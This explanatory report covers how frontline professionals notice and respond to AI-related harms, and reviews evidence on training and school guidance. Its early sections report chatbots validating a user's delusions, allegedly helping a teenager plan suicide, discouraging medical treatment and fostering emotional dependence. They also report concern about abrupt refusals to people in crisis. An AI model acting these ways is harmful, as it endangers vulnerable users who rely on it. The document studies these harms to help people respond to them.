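# How Clinicians, Teachers and Social Workers Come to Recognize and Respond to AI-Related Harms

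## The harms, the professionals and the steps from noticing to helping

Clinicians, teachers, school counselors and social workers now meet people whom AI may have harmed. One client may depend on a chatbot so heavily that the rest of his life suffers, another may have delusions that a chatbot reinforced, and a pupil may find that classmates have used an app to make sexual images of her. AI-related harm means harm to a person in which an AI system, or content made with one, plays a part. This definition is loose because in most cases nobody can say how much of the trouble the AI caused. Professionals who deal directly with patients, pupils or clients (frontline professionals) are often the first outsiders in a position to notice, but most of them trained before these products existed.

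Any one professional may see very little, as this invented composite case illustrates. Callum is seventeen, and his father died last year. Since the spring he has spent three or four hours most nights talking to a companion chatbot, which is designed for a continuing personal relationship with its user. In September he stopped going to his bereavement support group. His chatbot use and his leaving the group may not be connected, and he hasn't told anyone that they are.

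Callum's therapist sees him for 45 minutes every other week. She hears about low mood and bad sleep, and when she asked how the group was going, he told her he had left it. His teacher sees him every weekday and can compare him with how he was last year and with thirty others his age. He dozes through first period, hands in work late and eats lunch alone. The social worker, who helps the family with money and housing, is the only one who goes into the home. Callum's mother tells her that he talks to someone at two in the morning, and that she's glad he isn't out drinking. The social worker assumes he has a girlfriend. Grief could explain everything the three of them know as well as chatbot use could.

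### The main harms

Callum may be heading for unhealthy chatbot dependence, meaning use that a person struggles to control or do without and that damages daily life or relationships. The scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots, and estimates of how common it is vary with the definition, which researchers dispute. The questionnaire items in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, give a fair idea of what researchers look for: opening a chatbot without meaning to, putting off necessary tasks, losing sleep, damaging relationships, and feeling an "unbearable emptiness" when the chatbot seems distant. Users' own accounts are less clear-cut. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), people brought private troubles to companion chatbots, got support, and came back for more.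 One was sad to be venting to an AI because "it feels like I have no one else", and another missed the gifts and poems that the chatbot used to send. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analyzes teen-related Reddit discussions, which also describe trouble with schoolwork and chatbots taking the place of friends.

People can also come to rely emotionally on general-purpose assistants. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) discusses a study in which a month of routine conversation with one, without any prompt to seek emotional support, shifted people's preferences toward going to AI for support. The evidence on companion chatbots is mixed, however, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned review of the science. Some studies link heavy use with more loneliness, while others find that chatbots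 reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect.

"AI psychosis" is the popular name for psychotic symptoms, mainly delusions, that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use. "AI-associated psychosis" is the more careful label. One plausible mechanism is a loop in which a user voices a suspicion, the chatbot generates an agreeable and detailed reply, and the user comes back more certain, with more to build on. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes a minority of users who drift toward delusions or suicidal crisis over days or weeks. One was a 56-year-old former technology worker who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after months of conversations in which ChatGPT appeared to validate his belief that she had poisoned him. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes the danger as confined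 to vulnerable people and psychotic symptoms as a rare outcome.

Researchers have not settled whether chatbots cause any of these harms. People who are already unwell may use chatbots more, in which case heavy use is partly a symptom. Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem. They also cite OpenAI's figure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 490,000 people, show signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. The figure does not measure how many of these crises ChatGPT caused.

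A chatbot can fail a person in a suicidal crisis by going along with them. Morrin and colleagues describe a sixteen-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT, including over 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. The chatbot allegedly helped him with the plan. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. In a 40-turn test it published in October 2025, the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the conversation grew, while the October version was steadier. A chatbot can also fail by cutting the person off. Morrin and colleagues worry about abrupt refusals because imposed endings in psychotherapy tend to go with poorer outcomes, though they grant that this doesn't prove any specific chatbot rule harmful.

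Wrong health advice usually harms people through what they then do or don't do. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) reports two lawsuits against OpenAI. A Florida man alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment before a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) nearly killed him, and the family of a Seattle woman alleges that it gave her dangerous advice before she tapered off her epilepsy medication and died. Courts have yet to test these claims. Research on the accuracy of AI health advice is mixed. Patient Care Online's *Rethinking the Physician Response to Patient AI Use* (2026) cites an audit of five widely used chatbots in which about half of the answers were problematic and one in five highly problematic. It also cites a systematic review in which diagnostic accuracy ranged from 25% to 97.8% and language models beat clinicians in roughly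 a third of the studies. Audits like these lag behind the products, so a clinician can't safely assume that the chatbot was right or that it was wrong.

Unlike the harms above, sexual images made with AI can harm people who have never used AI. "Nudify" apps turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual one. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. Most victims are women and girls. Schools have reported pupils making and sharing such images of classmates, and abusive partners use them too. The images can do harm even if nobody believes they are real. Professionals will not identify these victims by asking how much time they spend with chatbots.

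### Events and patterns

Some of these harms are events and others are patterns. An image that goes round a school is an event, with a date, a file that a pupil can show to an adult, a person who made it and usually a rule that this person broke. Callum's evenings are a pattern, because there was no single night when things went wrong, and people don't fill in an incident form when a boy stops going to a group.

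Morrin and colleagues argue that the risk from chatbots in general often has no single tipping point, and that a person can deteriorate through compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people even when no message in the conversation looks unsafe. A parent or counselor who scrolls through the chat looking for the bad message may therefore find nothing and be wrongly reassured. The pattern is easier to see by comparing how the person lives now with how they lived six months ago, so a professional who has known them that long is better placed to notice it.

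Events are easier to notice and report than patterns, but Bengio and colleagues point out that embarrassment and fear of further harm still keep people and institutions from reporting them, and that nobody has good figures for how often pupils make these images of each other. The two kinds can also overlap. A pattern can end in an event, such as a suicide attempt, and the event is then what gets recorded. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarizes a review of 36 cases from press reports in which the time from first exposure to a bad outcome ranged from under 48 hours to months. Press reports favor dramatic cases, so that range is a poor guide to the typical one.

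### How many adults use AI for health

Polls of American adults give a sense of how many patients a clinician might ask about using AI for health. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in late June 2026, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and 25% use them to work out what is causing symptoms. The share was 44% among adults under 30 and 17% among those 65 and over. In a poll that KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, ran between late February and early March, 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, with 29% using it for physical health and 16% for mental health. When KFF (2026) asked in May how often people do this, 29% answered at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. The 34%, 32% and 29% figures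 answer different questions (ever, in the past year, at least monthly), so the gaps between them shouldn't be read as a trend. The growth since 2024 is more trustworthy because it comes from a like-for-like comparison. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest recent increases among adults 45 and older and first-time users, so the habit isn't limited to young people.

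Many of these people also see a professional. Physicians Practice's *7 ways to handle the patient who brought AI to the visit* (2026) reports that 59% of recent users in a West Health and Gallup survey turn to AI before a visit and 56% after one. In KFF's March poll, however, only 42% of those who had used AI for mental health advice followed up with a mental health professional, compared with 58% who followed up with a doctor or other provider after using it for physical health. Among all adults under 30, 16% had used AI for mental health advice and had not followed up with any professional, and changing how clinicians interview patients will not reach those who never see a clinician.

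None of these polls measures harm. Almost all of the health users in Pew's survey found the information at least somewhat helpful, and only 5% found it not too helpful or not helpful at all. But someone who was misled by a chatbot may well have found it helpful.

### From knowing to helping

Several things have to happen before a professional can help Callum. The table shows these steps for his therapist, but they are the same for his teacher or social worker.

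| Step | In Callum's case |
| --- | --- |
| The professional knows of the harm | The therapist has heard that chatbot use can crowd out other support |
| She notices, or asks | She asks what he does on nights when he can't sleep |
| The person discloses | He mentions "someone online", and then admits that it's a chatbot |
| She judges | She weighs whether this is a comfort, a symptom of depression or the reason he left the group |
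| She responds | She talks it through without mocking him or telling him to delete the app |
| She refers or reports | She finds another group, or follows crisis procedures if he is in danger |
| The person is better off | He sleeps, and he has people to talk to |

Any step from noticing to helping can fail. In Pew's survey, 18% of adults use chatbots to get health information that they are uncomfortable talking about, and someone who turned to a chatbot for privacy may not tell a therapist about it. Judging a person's risk is hard even with the whole conversation available. Morrin and colleagues warn that two people can type nearly the same words in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. Clinicians also have little time to respond. Robert Shpiner, a physician interviewed by Patient Care Online, tells colleagues to be curious about what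 the chatbot told the patient and treat it as part of the history, but he says they have about 15 minutes per patient.

A made-up example shows why it matters which step fails most often. Suppose disclosure happens 30% of the time and each of the other five steps up to referral succeeds 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, about 10 cases in 100 reach referral. Giving every professional perfect knowledge would raise that to 12, while doubling the disclosure rate would raise it to 20. Real steps aren't independent, because a therapist who knows more probably asks better questions and hears more. Training might therefore raise referrals by more than this, but the example is a reason not to rely on knowledge alone.

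Yet most studies measure professionals' knowledge. A researcher can do this with a questionnaire before and after a workshop and have the results the same afternoon. Few studies measure whether clients are better off, which requires a comparison group, clients' consent and months of follow-up. Between these are studies of practice, which use records or observation to measure whether professionals follow recommendations more often.

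### How trials measure a change in practice

Trials of practice usually measure effects by the adjusted risk difference. The term "risk" comes from epidemiology and here means how often something happens, so a higher risk can be good. For example, in a trial of a workshop that teaches clinicians to ask new patients about chatbots, a higher "risk" of asking would be the intended result.

| | Asked before | Asked after |
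| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinics with the workshop | 20% | 38% |
| Clinics without it | 25% | 33% |

After the workshop, its clinics were 5 percentage points ahead of the others. They had started 5 points behind, so the adjusted risk difference is 10 points: (38 − 33) − (20 − 25) = 10. Practice rose by 18 points with the workshop, but it also rose by 8 points without it, perhaps because chatbots were in the news. In every hundred first appointments, clinicians who had the workshop asked roughly ten more patients than they otherwise would have.

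Reviewers then have to summarize many trials. Suppose five trials found adjusted risk differences of 1, 4, 6, 9 and 40 points. The median, or middle value, is 6, and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the results, is 4 to 9. The average is 12, more than four of the five trials achieved, because the 40-point result raises it. Reviewers often give larger trials more weight, which changes the average again. A wide interquartile range is a sign that the effect depended heavily on who ran the training, where and for whom. All of these numbers measure whether clinicians asked, not whether any patient benefited.

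### Whom to ask, and how

Three ways of asking are easy to confuse. Routine inquiry means asking everyone about something in an ordinary interview, without a scored test, as when the therapist asks Callum about chatbots at his first appointment, along with sleep and alcohol. Case-finding means asking only those who show signs of a problem or belong to a high-risk group, as when she asks because he has dropped the support group. Screening means giving a standard test to everyone in a group, whether or not they show signs. For example, every pupil in Callum's year might fill in the same questionnaire, with a follow-up for those who score above a threshold. A screening test needs known error rates, but an interview question can be used without them because the clinician's judgment follows straight after it.

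*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) sets out what mental health clinicians can ask about a patient's AI use. The letters stand for AI use, why, attachment, reality and risk, and effect on functioning. A clinician first asks what the patient uses, then what it means to them, and then whether it has changed their beliefs, safety or daily life. Hudon and colleagues justify these questions by comparing them to questions about sleep, substance use and social media, which clinicians ask without presuming that anything is wrong. They say that AWARE is not a screening instrument and that the depth of questioning should depend on the patient and the time available. They based the framework on their reading of the literature and say it still needs to be validated.

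### Five views on what to do

People who want frontline professionals to get better at recognizing and responding to these harms disagree about how to do it. Some would train them, because they think professionals miss the harms when nobody has taught them what to look for. Others would impose guidelines and legal duties, so that whether a pupil gets help doesn't depend on whether her teacher attended a workshop. Some would have professionals ask everyone about chatbots, since a person like Callum may never raise the subject himself. Others doubt that knowledge or rules change much on their own, and would change the workplace instead, with feedback on what staff actually do, prompts at the right moment and a named person to refer cases to. Still others think the harms are too poorly understood for mass training or questioning, and would have governments and companies fix the products first.

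## The case for training: what courses and workshops change

Those who would begin with training think that frontline professionals are willing to help but unprepared to do it. On this view, a therapist may let a mention of a chatbot go by because nobody taught her that three hours a night with a companion chatbot deserves a follow-up question, or which question to ask, and a decent course could teach her both in an afternoon. Training also needs no new law and no cooperation from technology companies. Many professionals already have to take continuing education, and an online course costs little more for ten thousand people than for a hundred. The case for training depends on whether ignorance is what holds professionals back, and on whether they act differently after a course.

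### What clinicians miss

The most direct evidence of a gap comes from John Torous, head of digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. His *How to Talk to Patients About Their AI Use* describes a man in treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety who has stopped going to weekly support groups that used to help him and spends several hours each night talking to a chatbot. He says it understands him better than anyone. Torous's team sent a similar vignette to over 100 mental health clinicians and asked how they would respond.

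Most of the clinicians began with curiosity, as a teacher of therapists would hope, but Torous complains that it was unfocused. The vignette includes a dose (several hours a night), a feeling (the man thinks the chatbot understands him) and a lost function (the support group). Many clinicians never asked about the dose or the pattern of use, which Torous calls a teachable gap. A clinician who asks only what the chatbot means to the man might hear a lot about loneliness without learning that he goes to bed at four in the morning.

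It is less clear how much the vignette proves. A written answer shows what a clinician thinks of first, but one who sees a patient every week has other chances to ask. Torous does not say how many missed the dose. He also calls it a "pre-screening" vignette, which suggests that respondents were applying to join something. If so, they were probably more interested in the subject than most clinicians, and the average clinician may do worse.

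The team followed it with a learning collaborative, a discussion group of more than a dozen psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and other staff from six continents. The members compared cases and developed a short set of questions to ask patients. They also argued that clinicians need more than a general warning that AI makes mistakes or flatters people, because the same chatbot behavior can cause different harms in different conditions. Someone with OCD may go to a chatbot for reassurance, feel better for an hour and need the reassurance more the next day. A chatbot may agree with the distorted beliefs about food or weight of someone with an eating disorder, or keep a circular conversation going with someone who has depression.

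The organizers kept the group small enough for conversation, so they could not take every clinician who wanted to join. The team therefore built a free interactive course on how language models work, the risks that follow from their design, how to recognize worrying use, when to record it in a patient's notes and how to respond when a patient discloses it. Torous reports no results for the group or the course, so nobody can yet say whether the clinicians who took part now ask about dose.

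### How many have had any training

Teachers are no better prepared. Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee surveyed 806 US teachers, along with about a thousand students and a thousand parents, for *Hand in Hand* (2025), a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit. Of the teachers, 85% had used AI in the 2024–25 school year. About half had received any training or information about AI from their school, according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026). Only 11% had received any on how to respond when a student's AI use seems to be harming the student, K-12 Dive reported from the same survey. The share who were actually trained to respond may be lower still, because the summary in the center's *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools* refers to "training or information", and a link in a staff newsletter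 would count as information.

The students' answers suggest that teachers will need training. Laird and colleagues found that 42% of students said they or a friend had used AI for mental health support in the past school year. The same share said they or a friend had used AI as a friend or companion, and 19% reported a romantic relationship with an AI, either their own or a friend's. Several students can report the same friend, so these figures overstate how many students have done these things themselves. Twelve percent of students and 8% of teachers had heard of a sexual deepfake that depicted someone connected with their school.

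There seems to be no 2026 edition of this survey, and in June 2026 GovTech was still relying on the 2024–25 figures. Rubin's *Survey: Most Parents Want Students to Use AI in School* (2026), an EdSurge news story from November, reports that four in ten teachers have had no AI training at all. That is close to the earlier figure of about half, but it comes from a different survey and concerns AI in general, so a teacher could have had a day of training on lesson planning with AI and still not know what to do about Callum.

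Therapists report much the same. Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2026) surveyed 766 professionals in 30 countries between January and March 2026 for *Generative AI Adoption in Psychotherapy Practice Among Mental Health Professionals*. About 55% had used generative AI in their practice, and 81% had received no professional training on AI in the previous 12 months. The training question covered AI in general, so the answers are only indirect evidence of how many know about harms to clients. The sample is also skewed. Over half of the respondents practiced in Germany, and recruiting through professional networks and mailing lists probably reached clinicians with an interest in AI.

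The same survey invited comments, and 354 people left substantial ones. In Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2026), *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, many respondents admitted that they knew little about these tools and asked for education specific to psychotherapy instead of general digital skills. Respondents also feared that clients would become dependent or that a chatbot would reinforce a psychosis. Several blamed clients' reliance on AI for delays in seeking help, and one partly blamed it for a hospital admission. Blease and colleagues treat these reports with some caution because they may reflect news coverage as much as clinical experience.

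They agree that training is inadequate but conclude that it is not the main problem, because companies are running commercial products at scale in mental health without adequate regulation. Torous co-wrote both papers, so even the most prominent trainer in this field has endorsed the view that training alone won't be enough.

Neither survey covers social workers like the one who visits Callum's family to help with money and housing. Blease and colleagues included only social workers who provide psychotherapy.

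### What 215 trials of courses found

All of this shows a shortage of training, but not that more training would help. There appears to be no controlled evaluation of training on AI-related harms, meaning a study that compares professionals who had the training with similar ones who did not. A search of PubMed, the main index of medical research, for work since June 2025 finds none, though PubMed covers education and social work journals thinly, so a small study could exist there. Such a trial would be feasible, since Chen, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Teacher Gatekeeper Skills for Suicide*, randomized 84 Chinese schools, with 4,140 trainees, to an eight-session program on suicide risk or to a waiting list.

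Until someone runs a trial of a course on chatbots, the best evidence comes from courses on other subjects. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, collected the trials for health professionals in *Continuing education meetings and workshops* (2021), which covers 215 randomized trials with more than 28,000 professionals, most of them doctors and most in North America or Europe. The reviewers last searched for trials in November 2016, so none of these courses dealt with today's chatbots.

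The table gives the main results as adjusted risk differences, in percentage points, for courses compared with no course. A positive number means the course group did better.

| Outcome | Comparisons | Average | Median | Interquartile range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professionals follow the recommended practice | 65 | 6.79 | 4.00 | 0.29 to 13.00 |
| Patients do better | 15 | 3.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 4.00 |

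The averages are higher than the medians because a few very successful courses pull them up. The median is probably the better guide for someone deciding whether to book an ordinary course, and the average for someone estimating what a large program of many different courses would achieve in total.

Cochrane's confidence interval for the average effect on practice is narrow, from 6.62 to 6.97 points, but it describes only the uncertainty about that average. Results varied far more across comparisons. A quarter found an improvement of 0.29 points or less, and a quarter found 13 points or more.

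Some trials measured a quantity, such as how many tests a doctor ordered, instead of whether the doctor followed a recommendation. The reviewers reported these results as a percentage change relative to the comparison group, so the numbers look much bigger and can't be compared with those in the table. The pattern is the same, though, with practice improving by 44% on average (median 20%) and patient outcomes by 8% (median 2%).

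The patient results are the most discouraging. In half of the comparisons, the gain was a tenth of a percentage point or less, or at most one patient in a thousand. But a small effect on practice should lead to a roughly similar, small effect on patients. If a course leads doctors to ask seven more patients in a hundred about a problem, only those of the seven who have it can benefit, and only if the doctor has something useful to offer them. The reviewers rate the certainty of the findings on both practice and patients as moderate. They think further trials of courses against no course are so unlikely to change the findings that they won't update this comparison again.

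Training does better when compared with other ways of changing behavior, such as text messages, fees and office systems. In six trials with about 1,400 professionals, courses came out about 10 points ahead on average. Cochrane rates this evidence as low in certainty, and six trials can't settle much, but they are some evidence against the view that training is the weakest option.

### What an average course would do about chatbots

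Suppose that 20 of every 100 practitioners now ask new clients about chatbot use, and that this wouldn't change without a course. After a course with the average effect, about 27 would ask, and after one with the median effect, 24 would. At the bottom of the interquartile range the number would stay at 20. At the top it would rise to 33, which means two-thirds still wouldn't ask.

The course could still be worthwhile. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the 100 practitioners sees ten clients a year whose chatbot use is harming them, and that 30% of those clients would say so if asked. After the average course, practitioners would ask 68 more clients in the first year and hear about 20 more disclosures. If the course takes two hours, that is 200 hours of staff time, or ten hours for each person found. The median effect would give 12 disclosures, at about 17 hours each. Many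 things health services do are worse value than that, provided that the people found can get some help and the effect lasts the year. A clinic director and a skeptical researcher could reasonably reach opposite conclusions from the same seven points.

A course on chatbots might also have a larger effect than average, because it fits several of the conditions that Cochrane's reviewers linked to larger effects. Effects tended to be larger when few professionals followed the practice at the start, when the behavior was simple, when the outcome was important and when the aim was to get people to do more of something instead of less. Asking one extra question at a first appointment meets most of these conditions, but responding well to the answer does not, because it takes judgment. A course might therefore get many more therapists to ask Callum about his evenings but do little to improve how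 they respond to his answer.

An organizer can control other features. Larger effects were associated with shorter meetings, better attendance, take-home material, teaching by respected local colleagues, goal-setting and feedback on professionals' performance. People who favor changing the workplace regard goal-setting and feedback as the parts of training that produce the effects.

These patterns are weak guides, however. The reviewers tested 22 features, and with that many, about one would be expected to look important by chance. The trials they compared also differed in many ways at once. Follow-up prompts and skills training were associated with smaller effects, perhaps because organizers add them when they already expect the behavior to be hard to change. Some of the large effects are also suspect. Trials at high risk of bias reported bigger gains, and so did those with shorter follow-up,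 which could mean that the benefit fades.

### Lectures against interactive teaching

Many trainers are convinced that people learn little from lectures and that a good course needs discussion, cases and practice. Cochrane's earlier reviews gave them some reason to think so. *A hierarchy of effective teaching and learning to acquire competence*, a 2006 article on evidence-based medicine, summarizes the first review, in which 24 of 32 studies found a significant improvement in at least one main measure of practice. *Improving knowledge and changing behavior towards guideline based decisions in diabetes care* summarizes a later version, which included 81 trials and put the effect on practice at 6 points (interquartile range 1.8 to 15.9). The reviewers of that version thought that courses mixing lectures with interactive work did better.

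The 2021 version added 142 studies, and the advantage disappeared. Across all the trials, lecture-based teaching was now associated with slightly better results than interactive teaching. This pattern is a weak guide for the same reasons as the others, so it doesn't show that lectures are better. Finding out would require randomly assigning people to one kind of teaching or the other, and Cochrane found only three such trials that measured whether professionals followed a recommendation, with 370 professionals in total. The reviewers rate that evidence as very low certainty and say they don't know which works better.

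The question matters for chatbots because the two kinds of teaching reach very different numbers of people. A collaborative that must stay small to allow proper conversation can take about a dozen clinicians at a time, while a recorded lecture can reach every school in a state within days. Even if the small group changes each member's practice three times as much, the lecture produces far more change in total. Trainers who insist on discussion would need to show that a lecture has almost no effect.

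### Teaching school staff to notice suicide risk

For a teacher with a pupil like Callum, gatekeeper training is a closer comparison than doctors' courses. It prepares non-specialists, such as school staff, to spot people at risk of suicide, ask them about it and refer them. In both cases, the pupil may be hiding the problem, the question is awkward, and someone else has to provide the treatment.

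*How Do School Staff Benefit from Gatekeeper Training in Suicide Prevention?*, by Wyman, Brown and colleagues, describes a randomized trial, published in 2008, in 32 middle and high schools in Cobb County, Georgia, with about 55,000 students. The researchers grouped the schools by level and by the number of students referred the year before, then randomly chose half to have the training first while the others waited. Staff took a course of about 90 minutes called QPR ("question, persuade, refer"), which teaches the warning signs of suicide and how to ask a student about it directly, persuade the student to accept help and refer them to the right person. About three-quarters of the staff in the first group of schools took it. The researchers followed a random sample of 342 staff, 60% of them teachers.

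The results are effect sizes, which give the gap between trained and untrained staff in units of the usual spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. After a year, the trained staff were far more confident that they could act as gatekeepers (about 1.2) and get clinical help for a student (about 1.0). They knew somewhat more about warning signs and how to respond (a little under 0.5). They reported asking more students about suicide, but the effect was small (0.23). The training had no effect on how many students they asked about distress in general, or on whether students came to them with problems.

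A small share of the staff accounts for that 0.23. More than three-quarters did not ask any student about suicide at any point when the researchers checked, and the researchers estimated that 87% gained nothing on this measure. The increase came mainly from staff who were already asking students about suicide or distress before the course. Confidence, by contrast, rose most among those who started with the least, so a teacher could finish the training feeling ready to ask about suicide and still never do it. Gains in knowledge or attitudes did not predict who referred students a year later. Staff made more referrals if they asked students about distress and if students tended to confide in them.

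Wyman and colleagues designed the trial to choose between two accounts of how gatekeeper training works. On the surveillance model, suicidal students show warning signs that adults miss because they don't know them. Teaching the signs should then help all adults about equally, and a school should find more suicidal students as it trains more people. On the communication model, which they also call "engagement", many students hide their distress, many visible signs could have other causes, and adults learn that a student is suicidal by talking with them. Training should then mainly help adults who already have such conversations.

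The results and the students' own answers both favor the communication model. Students who had attempted suicide were less likely than others to turn to a counselor. Only 18% said they would talk to one if life overwhelmed them, compared with 38% of other students, and 22% thought a counselor could help, compared with 47%. Although the county had run a suicide prevention plan since 1987, its roughly 200 crisis referrals a year equaled only about 5% of the number of students who reported attempts.

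Most chatbot harm seems to call for the communication model too. Callum's teacher could learn that the changes she has seen in him can go with heavy chatbot use, but a list of signs wouldn't tell her whether chatbot use or grief was causing them. Someone has to ask him, and it would help if he liked that person. A sexual image of a classmate is a more definite sign, but a teacher will often hear of it only because the girl in the picture or a friend chose an adult to tell.

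The trial relied on staff to report their own behavior, and people who have just taken a course on asking about suicide may overestimate how often they ask. Cobb County also had strong suicide prevention before the trial, so the results may differ in a district that has none.

### Practice, online courses and the more favorable evidence

Staff who finish a course confident but still don't ask may need to rehearse the conversation. Cross, Seaburn and colleagues tested this in a school district in upstate New York (*Does Practice Make Perfect?*, 2011). Their main analysis covers 91 school staff and 56 parents, who all took a one-hour version of QPR. Half of them, chosen at random, then stayed for another 25 minutes of role play in groups of three, taking turns as the troubled student, the adult and an observer.

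The measure was better than a questionnaire. Each participant talked on video with an actor playing a distressed teenager, whose hints grew more pointed. Raters who didn't know which training each person had taken then scored five skills from 0 to 3. Those who had rehearsed averaged 11.9 out of 15 afterwards, against 11.1 for the others, and three months later they still led, 11.0 to 10.5. Most of the advantage was in general communication, such as listening and asking clarifying questions. The difference in asking directly about suicide was small enough to be chance. That may be partly because the trainers had everybody in the room say the question aloud together, which is a kind of rehearsal.

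In the three months after the course, both groups made about 0.75 referrals per person. Suicidal students are rare enough that a study of this size could easily miss a modest difference, so the trial can't show whether better skills lead to more referrals. It provides clearer evidence of how fast people forget. Right after training, 56% showed what Cross and colleagues count as adequate skills, which meant asking directly, encouraging the student to get help and naming somewhere suitable to go. Three months later 41% did, with no difference between those who had rehearsed and those who had not. An hour's course clearly can teach these skills, since in an earlier study by the same researchers the share with adequate skills rose from 10% before training to 54% after it. Cross and colleagues attribute the decline to lack of use, because most people who take the course won't meet a suicidal student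 for months.

Learning to ask about chatbots may be a more lasting skill than those taught in most gatekeeper training, though nobody has checked. Most teachers meet chatbot users every day, so they could start practicing the morning after a course and keep practicing. Asking a child about chatbots is also easier than asking whether they want to die.

Online courses are the cheapest way to reach everyone, and Torous's team chose that format once its small group had filled up. Robinson-Link, Hoover and colleagues (2020), in *Is Gatekeeper Training Enough for Suicide Prevention?*, studied teachers who took Kognito, an online gatekeeper course. The teachers felt better prepared and said they were more likely to step in, but the proportion of students they approached or referred did not change. More encouragingly, when a teacher's confidence grew, the share of students that teacher approached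 tended to grow afterwards. Confidence may therefore matter, even if the course didn't raise it enough to change the average.

Other studies found more benefit from training. Bockhoff, Ellermeier and Bruder (2022), in *Evaluation of a Suicide Prevention Program*, found that trained staff in 12 German secondary schools had more conversations with students in need, although students who attended their own workshops did not seek help more often. The schools were assigned to groups in turn rather than at random. An evaluation of gatekeeper training in Austria's national suicide prevention program found lasting gains in knowledge and attitudes and small gains in self-reported behavior. The most favorable overall result comes from *The Effects of Suicide Prevention Gatekeeper Training on Behavioral Intention* (Spafford, 2023), a meta-analysis of 43 studies, which found that training had a positive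 effect on both people's intention to intervene and whether they did.

Spafford warns that the studies were of low quality and that few followed people for long. An earlier systematic review, *School-based gatekeeper training programmes in enhancing gatekeepers' cognitions and behaviours*, had found the evidence on behavior mixed and randomized trials lacking. Studies without a comparison group probably overstate the effects of training, particularly when they rely on people's own reports, because participants have just learned what a good answer would be. That probably explains part of the gap between Spafford's result and those of the more careful trials. It may not explain all of it, since Wyman and colleagues, using random assignment and a year's follow-up, also found an increase in asking, though it was small and uneven.

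Because results are uneven, a school may get more from choosing whom to train than from training everybody longer. Wyman and colleagues suggest two levels, a short course that raises everyone's awareness and fuller training, with rehearsal, for the adults whom students already talk to. Cross and colleagues wonder whether it is reasonable to expect a brief course to turn everyone who takes it into an active gatekeeper. In Callum's school, the right person for the fuller course might be a coach or a librarian. The two-level plan is also untested, and Spafford could not compare advanced training with basic training because too few studies had looked at the advanced kind.

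## The case for guidelines and legal duties

Training reaches only the staff who take it. Even in the Cobb County trial, with researchers following the schools, about a quarter of the staff offered the training first did not take it. Trained staff also leave for other jobs and take what they learned with them. Supporters of guidelines and legal duties want something that covers staff who missed the training or were hired after it. They also want staff and schools to be answerable. If Callum's teacher watches him doze through first period for a whole term and tells nobody, the school needs a written standard to hold her to account for not reporting it, and an inspector needs one to hold the school to account.

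England is a good place to test this view because its schools work under statutory guidance. They are legally required to "have regard to" this guidance, which means taking it seriously and departing from it only for a good reason, so it is less binding than a statute but more binding than advice. The Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education* (KCSIE) is guidance of this kind, and it also restates duties that schools must obey outright. It covers state and independent schools as well as colleges. KCSIE is more than a decade old, and the department revises it almost every year. The edition in force since September 2026 covers chatbots.

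### Six words about chatbots

KCSIE sorts online risks into content, contact, conduct and commerce. Contact risk used to mean harmful interaction with other people online, such as an adult who poses as a child. Smoothwall's *KCSIE 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that sells filtering software to schools, quotes the words added to paragraph 163, "generative AI applications that simulate this". SWGfL's *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026* (2026), from a UK online safety charity, interprets these words as including chatbots and companion-style systems. Callum's evenings could therefore count as a safeguarding matter, though a school might once have treated them as a private hobby.

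The new edition came into force on 1 September 2026, a little over six months after the department opened a consultation on it on 12 February. The consultation paper, the Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education 2026* (2026), had two questions under the heading of AI. They concerned two new paragraphs that point schools to the department's policy on generative AI and to online training materials, and neither was about chatbots as a contact risk. The consultation closed on 22 April with 2,122 responses. The department published the new edition "for information" on 7 July and told schools to keep using the 2025 edition until the end of August. Smoothwall and SWGfL were describing the July text, and The Key's *Keeping Children Safe in Education (KCSIE)* (2026), from a support service for school leaders, notes that the department made some further changes before September.

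Respondents still raised concerns about harmful chatbot interactions and about AI standing in for pastoral support, according to the Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education 2026 Government consultation response* (2026). Many doubted that a document revised once a year could keep up. In principle, 64% supported the two paragraphs and 5% opposed them. Fewer (35%) said the addition gave enough clarity and support for managing the risks, while 23% said it did not and the rest had no view or thought the question didn't apply to them. Among those who answered yes or no, about four in ten said no. Some said the wording was too general and relied too much on links to other documents.

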